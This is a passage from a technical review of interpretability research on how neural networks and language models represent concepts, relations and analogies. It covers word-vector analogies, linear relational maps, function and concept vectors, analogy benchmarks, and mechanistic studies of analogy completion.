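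Their method looks for this pattern by comparing two models. One is a concept bottleneck model, which has to predict a set of human-named concepts first and can use only those predictions to reach its answer. The other is a sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. Let Z be the similarity between the directions of two named concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an autoencoder feature. The three are "frustrated" if

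sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂).

If Z = −0.5, S₁ = −0.6 and S₂ = −0.7, the product S₁ · S₂ is +0.42, which has the opposite sign to Z. The frustration score for the two concepts is the largest absolute value of S₁ · S₂ over all the features that conflict with them. Such a conflict is a warning, not a logical contradiction, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another.

Ordinary similarity between directions did not reveal frustration reliably, because it gives weight to directions that don't matter for the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a third model to predict the answer directly from the activations, and replace the ordinary dot product of two directions u and v with uᵀFv. The matrix F is the average of

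p(1 − p)ggᵀ

over inputs on which the third model is uncertain, where p is its predicted probability of a "yes" answer and g is the gradient of its score. Directions that affect the answer count for more, as do uncertain inputs, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. In 50 simulations of the traveller's world, this measure was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.0054, here the significance level), while ordinary similarity did not reliably tell them apart (p = 0.118). In other simulations, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate, although a model that was free to use all the information did about equally well whether the missing concepts conflicted with the named ones or reinforced them.

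Parisini and colleagues also tried the measure on two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The named concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the missing concept was sentiment intensity, which rises with both. The second was telling gulls from terns. The named concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept to the bottleneck model reduced the frustration between the other two. The evidence is modest, since the p-value in each case was 0.0488, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05.

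In these tests, the researchers already knew the missing concept and had labels for it. The results suggest that the measure can detect a known gap, but they don't yet show that it can lead people to a concept they lack. To show that, someone would have to start from the conflicting autoencoder feature, work out what it represents, and test on new data whether adding it improves the model.

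## Relations and analogies as directions in representation space

Agreement about which things are alike does not show whether a network represents the relations between them. A concept activation vector is a direction that marks a property of one input, such as stripes. The simplest proposal is that relations are directions too. On this view, the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram, and king − man + woman is close to the vector for "queen".

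Mikolov and colleagues made this idea famous in 2013 with word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector learned from text. Using their best vectors, they correctly answered 39.6% of questions about the forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs, whereas guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right.

### How the scoring rule can create a success

For the question "a is to a* as b is to what?", the rule picks

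answer = the word x with the largest cos(x, b + a* − a),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Most studies add a condition: the answer may not be a, a* or b.

This condition can turn a failure into a success. Suppose "cat" is at (5, 1), "cats" at (5, 1.3), "dog" at (2, 1) and "dogs" at (2.3, 1.5). The offset from "cat" to "cats" is (0, 0.3), so the predicted plural of "dog" is (2, 1.3). In a straight line, this point is 0.30 from "dog" and 0.36 from "dogs", so the nearest word is "dog", which is wrong. Once the condition rules out "dog", the answer becomes "dogs". Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it would give "dogs", because no other permitted word is nearby. (The cosine ignores length and would choose "dogs" in this small example, but real word vectors have the same problem with the cosine.)

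Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score to show where such successes come from. Writing o_a for a* − a and o_b for b* − b, where b* is the correct answer, the dot product behind the cosine is

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b.

In the example, the three terms are 6.1, 0.15 and 0.3. Only the second compares the two offsets, and it makes up about 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest comes from the similarity of "dog" and "dogs".

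### The evidence against the test

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the condition that excludes the input words as answers and found that the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of b without using the offset was right 70% of the time, and reversing the offset was right 45% of the time. The full rule was only about 10 points more accurate than the nearest neighbour.

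Linzen also reversed the questions. If a constant offset leads from cities to states, the same offset in reverse should lead back. But accuracy fell from 69% to 17% for US cities and from 90% to 53% for common capitals. The offset still helped overall, as the full rule averaged 60% accuracy across all 14 categories, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour.

*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) used a harder set of 98,000 questions about 40 relations. Accuracy fell as the words in a question lay further apart. It was 59% for inflections such as "student : students" but 8% for derived words such as "home : homeless". Excluding the question's own words as answers also makes some questions impossible, such as "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the correct answer is "white". Rogers and colleagues add that a failed question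 doesn't prove the information is missing, since a trained classifier can recover some relations that the offset misses.

A better test should compare the offsets directly, but their similarity can also mislead, since it can be high only because countries occupy one region and capitals another. Suppose France is at (0, 0), China at (0, 1), Paris at (10, 1) and Beijing at (10, 0). The two correct country-to-capital offsets have a cosine of 0.98, but the offsets for the wrong pairs, France with Beijing and China with Paris, have a cosine of 1. A high cosine is therefore not enough to show that there is a "capital of" direction linking each country to its own capital.

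Fournier and colleagues therefore measure pairing consistency. They shuffle the second words of the pairs and compute how often two true offsets are more similar to each other than two shuffled ones are. This is an AUC, so a score of 0.5 is chance level. The table shows their results for word2vec, a widely used set of word embeddings.

| Kind of relation | Accuracy with the question's words excluded | Accuracy with all words allowed | Pairing consistency |
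|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student : students) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.85 |
| Derivation (home : homeless) | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
| World knowledge (Athens : Greece) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.56 |
| Word meaning (sofa : couch) | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.54 |

The critics were right about the test, but word2vec represents inflections by fairly consistent offsets. For relations based on world knowledge or word meaning, the offsets within true pairs are hardly more parallel than those within shuffled pairs.

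### When word statistics produce offsets

A theory of word statistics helps explain this pattern. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes and assumes that each attribute independently affects which words occur together. Suppose words of the same gender occur together 1.6 times as often as chance would predict, and words of different gender 0.4 times as often. Suppose the ratios for royalty are 1.8 when two words match and 0.2 when they differ. Because the attributes are independent, the ratios multiply. "King" and "queen" differ in gender but match in royalty, so they occur together 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 times as often as chance would predict.

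Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. With g = 1 for masculine and −1 for feminine words, and r = 1 for royal and −1 for other words, the logarithm of the ratio for words i and j is

PMI(i, j) = 0.69 gᵢgⱼ + 1.10 rᵢrⱼ − 0.73.

Word embeddings approximate pointwise mutual information (PMI) values by dot products. If the constant is left out, dot products of vectors of the form (0.83g, 1.05r) equal these values exactly. "King" is then (0.83, 1.05), "man" is (0.83, −1.05) and "woman" is (−0.83, −1.05), so king − man + woman is (−0.83, 1.05), the vector for "queen".

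The theory also explains the strange earlier finding that the analogy still holds when every co-occurrence of pairs such as "king" and "queen" is deleted from the data. With eight binary attributes there are 256 possible words, and each has only one partner that differs from it in gender alone. Deleting those pairs changes 1 in 256 entries of the co-occurrence table, and gender still affects all the others. Korchinski and colleagues deleted such pairs from Wikipedia co-occurrence counts and found little loss of accuracy.

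On this account, a constant offset should appear when a relation changes only one attribute. Making a noun plural comes close to this, but the relations in "sofa : couch" and "blood : red" do not, which fits the low pairing consistency for word meaning and world knowledge. Real words fit the model imperfectly because many have several senses and some attributes apply only to certain kinds of word.

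Other relations produce other shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that if how often two months co-occur depends only on the time between them, their representations form a circle. They found such circles in both word embeddings and language models. On a circle, "next month" cannot be a constant offset. If the circle has radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and the months 30 degrees apart, the step from January to February is (−0.13, 0.5), while the step from July to August is the opposite, (0.13, −0.5). Adding the January-to-February step to July gives a point closest to June. Rotating by 30 degrees gives the correct next month in every case.

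Nava and Wyart (2026) study "is a" relations in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They observe that words closer together in WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings, occur together more often. In their example of organisms, each extra step in the hierarchy reduces the co-occurrence measure to about 29% of its previous value. They prove that, given this pattern, the strongest directions in the embeddings separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate finer branches, such as birds and fish. The vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score output words showed the same pattern.

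Counts of word pairs are therefore enough to produce parallelograms, circles and hierarchies. Finding one of these shapes in a language model shows that its vectors reflect a regularity of language, but it doesn't show that the model uses the shape to answer questions.

### Relations as linear maps

A language model computes a new representation of a word in each context, which allows a more flexible account of relations than a constant offset. Hernandez and colleagues proposed one in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They approximate a relation r, such as "plays the instrument", by a map from the representation s of a subject (Miles Davis) to the representation o of an object (trumpet):

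o ≈ W_r s + b_r

If W_r leaves s unchanged, the relation is again a constant offset. But W_r can also rotate vectors, which the relation "next month" requires, or keep the part of s about instruments and discard the part about birthplaces.

To find the map, they run the model on a few prompts that express the relation and compute how a small change in s would change o. They average these derivatives over the examples to get W_r, and choose b_r so that the map agrees with the examples on average. The procedure assumes only that the model's computation is smooth near the examples. In one dimension, it would approximate o = s² near s = 3 by 6s − 9, which is almost exact at 3.1 (9.60 instead of 9.61) but wrong at 5 (21 instead of 25). The map therefore has to be tested on new subjects, as *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) points out. Hernandez and colleagues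 found that it worked on them for a variety of relations.

A map also suggests how to change the model's answer for Miles Davis from "trumpet" to "tuba". One finds a change Δs such that W_r Δs = o(tuba) − o(trumpet) and adds it to the subject's representation. If the model then answers "tuba" but still gives the right birthplace, it probably reads the instrument from the part of the representation that the map identified.

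Maps can instead be trained on many examples. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained them to predict the output vector of the correct object and tested them on new subjects. At the best layer, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct object ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people. Hernandez and colleagues had reported no such linear relation for output vectors, but they used only a few examples per relation. A trained map is a kind of probe, though, so its success does not show that the model finds the object in this way.

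*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) reports that how well a linear map fits a relation varies with the model, the layer and the phrasing of the relation. A map extracted with one phrasing therefore needs testing with others. The paper suggests that linear maps work better when the model has added the relevant facts to the subject's representation before it processes the relation. In all seven models tested, the paper's measure of this predicted which relations had accurate maps, even after controlling for how common the answers were. A map may therefore describe a lookup that the model has largely completed.

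### Function vectors

People can also convey a relation through examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:". Language models often continue such a list correctly, an ability called in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, carry a compact representation of the task.

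*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) sets out the extraction procedure. Researchers run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer show the relation. Next, they put one head's average output into the model while it reads a shuffled prompt, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If it rises from 5% to 25%, the head's effect is 0.20. They average the effects over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest averages. The function vector for task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

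v_t = Σ ā_h(t), summed over the selected heads h

Adding the "antonym" vector while the model reads only "fast:" can make it answer "slow". Todd and colleagues found strong effects of this kind in middle layers, including in ordinary text unlike the original examples. To some extent, they could also add two function vectors to make the model perform a more complex task. The vectors often contained information about the possible answer words, but that information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vectors.

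Later work found limits. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that adding a function vector failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples. In other models, the vectors that worked came almost entirely from the colon just before an answer. Davidson and colleagues, in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), found that describing a task and demonstrating it produce different function vectors, which suggests that a function vector represents more than the relation between the words.

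### Concept vectors that hold across formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define abstraction as invariance. If t is a change that preserves the concept, such as translating the question into French, an abstract representation f satisfies

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every input x that expresses the concept. Function vectors failed this test. In two Llama 3.1 models, they grouped open questions by concept across languages, but multiple-choice questions formed a group of their own whether they concerned antonyms or categories.

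The researchers then selected heads by what they represent instead of what they cause. They scored each head by representational similarity analysis, replacing the human ratings with 1 for each pair of prompts that share a concept and 0 for every other pair. For example, with four prompts that combine two concepts and two formats, a head scores 1 if its outputs match when, and only when, the concepts match, and −0.5 if they match when, and only when, the formats match. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. For the same concept, the average similarity between concept vectors was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, so the vectors were nearly but not completely invariant.

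In a larger study of seven relations and four models, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions for the same relation. The five best attention heads for function vectors and the five best for concept vectors did not overlap in any of the models.

They tested what each vector does by giving Llama 3.1 70B a list that mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. They then added "antonym" vectors extracted from three kinds of question. The table shows which token's probability rose most and by how many percentage points.

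| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word for "sweet" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions in English | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector carried over the language or layout of the prompts it came from, while the concept vector favoured the same answer each time. This example is favourable because the researchers had chosen the intervention strength and the number of heads using antonym prompts. Across the other relations, concept vectors also had more consistent effects, but function vectors had larger ones when their source prompts matched the task. In the 2025 study, "antonym" vectors of both kinds had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice questions.

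Another test mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English. Concept vectors extracted from English questions made the model more likely to produce the Spanish antonym. This suggests that the vectors strengthen the antonym relation and that the prompt determines the output language.

### Abstractions that the model may not use

Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples. In the 2025 study, adding a function vector to such prompts produced the correct answer 58% of the time in the 70B model and 50% in the 8B model, compared with 2% and 14% for a concept vector. A concept vector can strengthen a relation already present in the prompt, but it rarely makes the model perform the task without examples. It can also represent the right relation when the model's answer is wrong.

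If abstraction is defined as invariance, a function vector is closer to "antonym in a multiple-choice question" than to "antonym". But it isn't entirely tied to its format. When Opiełka and colleagues moved head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into shuffled open-ended English ones, the best head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. The heads that mattered in these transfers were function-vector heads, never concept-vector heads.

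Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for the concept vectors. They may detect the relation so that other heads can carry it out, or they may belong to a backup mechanism that isn't necessary for ordinary prompts. The patching experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they tested one head at a time, and several heads may carry the same information. A stronger test would ablate all the concept-vector heads together, with a new probe and random heads as controls. If accuracy barely changed, the model would contain an abstraction that isn't necessary for the task.

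Even this kind of abstraction did not appear for every relation. For "previous" and "next", the 2025 study found no head with a score above 0.16, whereas the maximum for antonyms, categories and translation was 0.75. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 98% of questions about familiar lists, such as weekdays and letters, correctly. But on puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place and 0% with ten. These figures are rough because each alphabet had only 20 prompts, but they suggest that the model relied more on memorised lists than on a general idea of "next".

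The method looks only for linear representations, so it could have missed a nonlinear representation of "next". Lee and colleagues raise the broader limitation that research on function vectors has mostly used simple tasks such as antonyms. A vector for "antonym" represents one relation between two words, but Gentner's solar system analogy requires several connected relations and a record of which object takes which place in each. A single direction does not provide that record.

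## Tracing how a language model completes an analogy

To complete an analogy, a language model has to keep track of which object plays which role and then assign those roles to new objects. Researchers had to establish that language models can do this before tracing how, and they disagreed about it for several years.

### The claim of emergent analogy

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy problem without training it on any of them. In one kind, the solver sees "a b c d" become "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In harder problems the second string has a different form, such as "i i j j k k l l", where the last two letters have to advance together. GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 university students on these letter problems. It also outscored students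 on number grids, and it could not have memorised those answers because Webb and colleagues had designed the grids for the study.

GPT-3 was weaker on stories. Each question gave a source story and two others with similar events, but only one of the two had the same pattern of causes as the source. When the characters and objects differed from those in the source story, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing, and students clearly outperformed it. GPT-4 did better in an early test. In another task, GPT-3 read about a genie who moved jewels between two bottles, then had to work out how to move gumballs between two bowls. It could list the main correspondences between the story and the problem but couldn't turn them into a workable solution.

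### Altered alphabets

The ordinary alphabet appears very often in a language model's training text, so critics tested models with invented alphabets instead. If an invented alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z and "m q a" becomes "m q t", then "q a t" should become "q a z". A model that relies on the ordinary alphabet would answer "q a u". In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West found that GPT-3 did poorly with an invented alphabet and larger steps between letters, while people still did well.

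*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested three GPT models and about 260 people on analogy problems using 28 shuffled alphabets and several made of symbols. On simple problems, people remained accurate while the models' accuracy fell sharply. On complex ones, both did poorly even with the normal alphabet. In number-grid problems, moving the missing cell away from its usual corner lowered the models' accuracy but not people's, while replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. In story analogies, the order of the options affected the models' answers but not people's.

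Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models had trouble with counting, not with analogy. GPT-4 could solve the altered problems when it could write and run code, which it used only to look up each letter's position. Lewis and Mitchell's data partly conflict with this explanation, because their models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet when asked directly. But an analogy requires several such steps in one answer, and a model that can do one step may still fail when it has to do several.

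Tests of newer models have largely settled whether the ability exists. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 600 problems that used adjacent letters of a shuffled alphabet and 600 that used every second letter.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
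| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In an earlier study, people scored 51.5% on the harder version. GPT-5.4 scored far higher, so language models are not inherently unable to solve these problems, but the other scores show that not every recent model solves them well. On the harder version, three of the five models did worst at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. Kimi-K3 scored 48% on this task, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet, so testing a second one would be a useful check.

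Progress on abstraction puzzles has been even faster. In the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. Each task in the second version had been solved by at least two members of the public, but the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) still described leading models as close to human performance on the first version and much weaker on the second and third.

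The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not treat this as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

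These results show that language models have a real ability to complete analogies. Researchers trying to explain this ability have so far traced it only in smaller models and on simpler problems.

### Excluding missing knowledge and shortcuts

Lee and colleagues examined three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A typical problem was "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", with the answer "George Orwell". A model could fail because it doesn't know who wrote *1984*, so the researchers also gave it "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is", and kept the analogy only if the model completed both correctly.

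A model could also answer correctly without using the analogy if it would continue "1984 is to" with "George Orwell" on its own. To rule this out, the researchers deleted either "Jane Austen" or the whole first pair, and excluded the problem if the model still gave the right answer.

The researchers generated 50,000 analogies, of which between 1,733 and 2,600 remained for each model. The models got 43–57% of these wrong although they knew both facts, which shows that knowing the facts is not enough to complete an analogy. These percentages are not error rates for analogies in general, because the remaining problems are a small and unusual selection. The researchers then sampled 500 successes and 500 failures per model.

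### What attention knockout showed

The model predicts its answer at the final word, "to". Lee and colleagues blocked attention from that word to each earlier part of the sentence in about a fifth of the layers at a time.

Blocking "Persuasion" had little effect. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" lowered accuracy, mainly in the middle and upper layers, and the effect for "Jane Austen" came in slightly earlier layers. This suggests that the activation at "Jane Austen" already contains the information from the first pair that is used at the final word. A transformer reads from left to right, so the activation at "Persuasion" may already include the book's author, learned in training, but not which relation the pair will express, since that becomes clear only at "Jane Austen".

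In failed analogies, blocking the linking word "as" in the early and middle layers often changed the answer. Here the researchers counted any change, including from one wrong answer to another, so the result shows that "as" influences the wrong answers, but not that it causes the failure.

### Relations and attributes in right and wrong answers

Next, Lee and colleagues looked for two kinds of information using Patchscopes, a method in which a model generates a description of its own activations. They counted attributive information, which concerns the entity itself, as present if the description mentioned something related to the entity in Wikipedia. To test for relational information, they used a prompt with solved examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and checked whether the model output the right relation, here "author of".

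Attributive information was present through the middle and upper layers whether the final answer was right or wrong, but relational information was much scarcer when the answer was wrong. In those cases, the model usually still represented Jane Austen as a novelist, but less often as the writer of the first book.

A weakness of this comparison is that the prompt may give away the relation. To read the relation from the activation at "1984", the researchers inserted the activation at "x" in a prompt that ended with "x is to George Orwell", and a famous novelist's name may be enough to suggest "author of". This hint was present for both successes and failures, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between them. However, the successes might involve better-known pairs, which would make both the analogy and the description easier. Repeating the test with an activation from an unrelated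 word would show how much the prompt contributes.

### How many failures the two repairs explain

If some failures occur because the model did not extract the relation from the first pair, a better first pair should help. Lee and colleagues took failed analogies for three relations (author, composer and official language) and replaced the first pair with one from a successful analogy for the same relation. For the analogies that still failed, they copied the activation at the second entity, such as "Jane Austen", into the linking word "as" to help the relation reach the rest of the sentence.

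| Model | Failures corrected by a new first pair | Remaining failures corrected by patching | Failures left after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 44.7% |

Gemma-7B has the two highest correction rates. Out of 1,000 failures, a new first pair corrects 384. Patching corrects 38.1% of the remaining 616, or 235, which leaves 381. So even in the best case, 38.1% of failures remain unexplained (the match with the patching rate is a coincidence). For Llama-2-13B, half of the failures remain unexplained.

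Both repairs probably look more successful than they are. Any change to a prompt can turn some wrong answers into right ones, so the new first pair should be compared with one from another failed analogy. For patching, the researchers tried every combination of source and target layer and reported the best. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers, which gives 1,600 combinations, and some will do well by chance. Testing the chosen combination on a separate set of failures would give a fairer success rate, as it would when choosing a layer for a probe.

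Still, Lee and colleagues' main conclusion is plausible. People mostly struggle to find the relation in an analogy and can apply it easily once they have it, whereas these models seem to have difficulty with both steps.

### Aligning two stories

To test longer analogies, Lee and colleagues used 360 questions, each with a source story, an analogous target story and a distractor that shared many of the source's nouns. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as correct only if the model chose the right story both times. The three models, all chat versions of similar size, scored between 42% and 61%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

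To measure how the stories line up inside a model, the researchers compared every token in the source story with every token in another story, using the cosine similarity of their activation vectors. Two tokens form a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token. The alignment score is

MAS = mutual best matches / number of tokens in the shorter story.

Suppose one story is about water in a house and the other about air in the lungs, with these similarities between three words of each:

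| | air | windpipe | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| pipe | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| house | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's best match, and so are "house" and "lungs". The best match for "pipe" is "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "pipe" has no mutual match. The score is 2/3.

When a model answered correctly, the source story aligned better with the target than with the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When it answered wrongly, the distractor aligned better in most layers. The alignment score is therefore correlated with correct answers, but the researchers did not test whether changing the alignment changes the answer.

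The score also measures only part of Gentner's definition of a mapping. It checks that words pair off one to one, but not that the words in one domain are related to each other in the same way as their counterparts in the other. "Water" could match "air" because both are substances, even if the model did not represent that each flows through a system of tubes.

Lee and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish source–target pairs from source–distractor pairs. The probes averaged 82.9% accuracy in layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model. But the distractors were chosen for their shared nouns, so a probe could succeed by detecting repeated words. A baseline that only counts shared nouns would show how much of the 82.9% is evidence of analogy, as the distance baseline did for McGovern and colleagues' rhetorical parallels.

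### Growing an analogy in a small model

Nobody knows exactly which facts and analogies were in a pretrained model's training text. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts.

Imagine two families, one made up of Ann, Bob and Cy and the other of Dee, Ed and Flo. Every ordered pair in the first family has a relation with an arbitrary label, so Ann might be related to Bob by r17 and Bob to Cy by r4. The second family has the same pattern, with r17 from Dee to Ed and r4 from Ed to Flo. The model learns three kinds of fact:

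- single relations, such as "Ann, r17, Bob"
- compositions of two relations, such as "Ann, r17, r4, Cy"
- correspondences between the families, such as "Ann, f, Dee", where f means "corresponds to".

The researchers left some compositions and correspondences out of the training data. If "Cy, f, Flo" is missing, the model has to recognise that Flo has the same place in one family as Cy has in the other.

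The model acquired its abilities in a fixed order: it first memorised the training facts, then composed relations in new combinations, and only later completed new analogies. Analogy was also more fragile. It did not appear with only 100 relation labels, probably because too many entities then looked alike. With 1,000 labels, the model learned to complete analogies but lost the ability as training continued. A moderate penalty on large weights made analogy appear sooner, while a strong one prevented it but left composition intact.

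The standard version had 20 entities forming ten correspondences, so holding out 10% left one test question per run. A model could answer it by elimination, since only one member of the second family would lack a partner. But models did worse at analogy when the researchers replaced some of the second family's relations with random ones, and failed when enough relations were removed. Neither change would affect a model that used elimination. Models also completed analogies in versions with 100 entities.

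### Dirichlet energy and the added vector

To see what changed inside the model, Minegishi and colleagues measured how close corresponding entities were in representation space. They used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the vector for entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j correspond and 0 otherwise. Suppose that early in training Ann is at (0, 0), Dee at (3, 4), Bob at (2, 0) and Ed at (−1, 0). Counting each pair once, the energy is 25 + 9 = 34. If Dee then moves to (1, 1) and Ed to (3, 1), the energy falls to 2 + 2 = 4.

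The two families now have the same shape, and the step from each member to its counterpart is always (1, 1). If the vector for f is also (1, 1), the model can complete the analogy by addition:

h(counterpart) ≈ h(entity) + h(f)

With Cy at (0, 2), this gives (1, 3), which is where Flo should be. In the transformer, attention copies information about Cy to the position of f, and the residual stream adds the two together. This is the same parallelogram as in word embeddings, but here it arises only from the relations that the two families share.

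During training, the energy fell and attention from f to the entity rose before the model could complete new analogies. The cosine between f and the step to the counterpart rose together with accuracy. In the run that later lost the ability, the energy went back up.

Dirichlet energy measures closeness, though, but an analogy by addition needs parallel steps. If the step were (3, 4) for both pairs, addition would work perfectly, but the energy would be 50, higher than at the start. Halving all the coordinates would divide the energy by four without changing the structure. A fall in energy is therefore convincing only alongside the cosine measure, which compares the directions of the steps.

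### Model size and signs in pretrained models

Larger models were consistently better at composition but not at analogy. Models with vectors of length 64 almost never learned analogy, those with length 128 or 256 learned it more often, and those with length 512 had more difficulty. Deeper models also did worse at analogy at the standard settings.

Minegishi and colleagues warn against concluding that depth prevents analogy. They had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every model. When they tried other rates, deeper models reached high accuracy. The uneven effect of size may therefore reflect how hard analogy is to train more than what large models can represent.

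The researchers looked for the same signs in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their prompt presented two small sets of entities, e1 to e3 in one and e4, e6 and e7 in the other. It gave relations within each set, stated that e1 corresponds to e6, and asked for the counterpart of e3. Across the later layers, the energy between corresponding entities fell and the probability of the right answer rose. Llama models behaved similarly, as did the larger Gemma model on a set of analogies in ordinary language. Computing the energy for wrong pairings as well would be a useful control, because the energy between corresponding entities could also fall if all the vectors in a layer moved closer together.

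The smaller Gemma model's success depended heavily on the notation. It gave the right answer a probability of 74% with entities written as "e" and a number in angle brackets, but only 9% with bare numbers. Lewis and Mitchell found a similar sensitivity to format in GPT models. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence about the mechanism is correlational and that stronger tests would have to change the geometry directly.

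### Transfer through shared features

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) study a simpler inference, in which a model learns that chairs are for resting, that sofas are for resting and that sofas are furniture, then concludes that chairs are furniture. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can make this inference if it learns all three facts together, because the shared use gives "chair" and "sofa" nearly the same representation.

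Suppose training places "sofa" at (1, 0) and "chair" at (0.9, 0.2). From sofas alone, the model then learns to compute the score for "furniture" as 3 times the first coordinate. Sofas score 3 and chairs score 2.7, so the category carries over to chairs. If "chair" were at (0, 1), it would score 0.

Whether the two representations align depends on the order of training. If the model learns the shared use first, they align, and a category learned later for one applies to both. If it learns that sofas are furniture before it learns what they are used for, the representations do not align. The table shows how often models made the inference in experiments.

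| Model | All facts together | Sofa's category last | Sofa's use last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on artificial data | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The proof partly assumes the failure because, before introducing the last fact, it freezes the layer that could align the representations. But GPT-2 also failed when all of its layers kept training, so the effect doesn't depend on that assumption.

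The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect of order. In Llama-3-1B, joint training made the representations slightly more similar than when the category came last, yet the model made the inference less often. In Qwen-3-8B, similarity between whole representations hardly distinguished the conditions, so Xu and colleagues kept only the strongest 20% of certain activations. Because they chose this measure after the first one failed, its agreement with the theory is less convincing.

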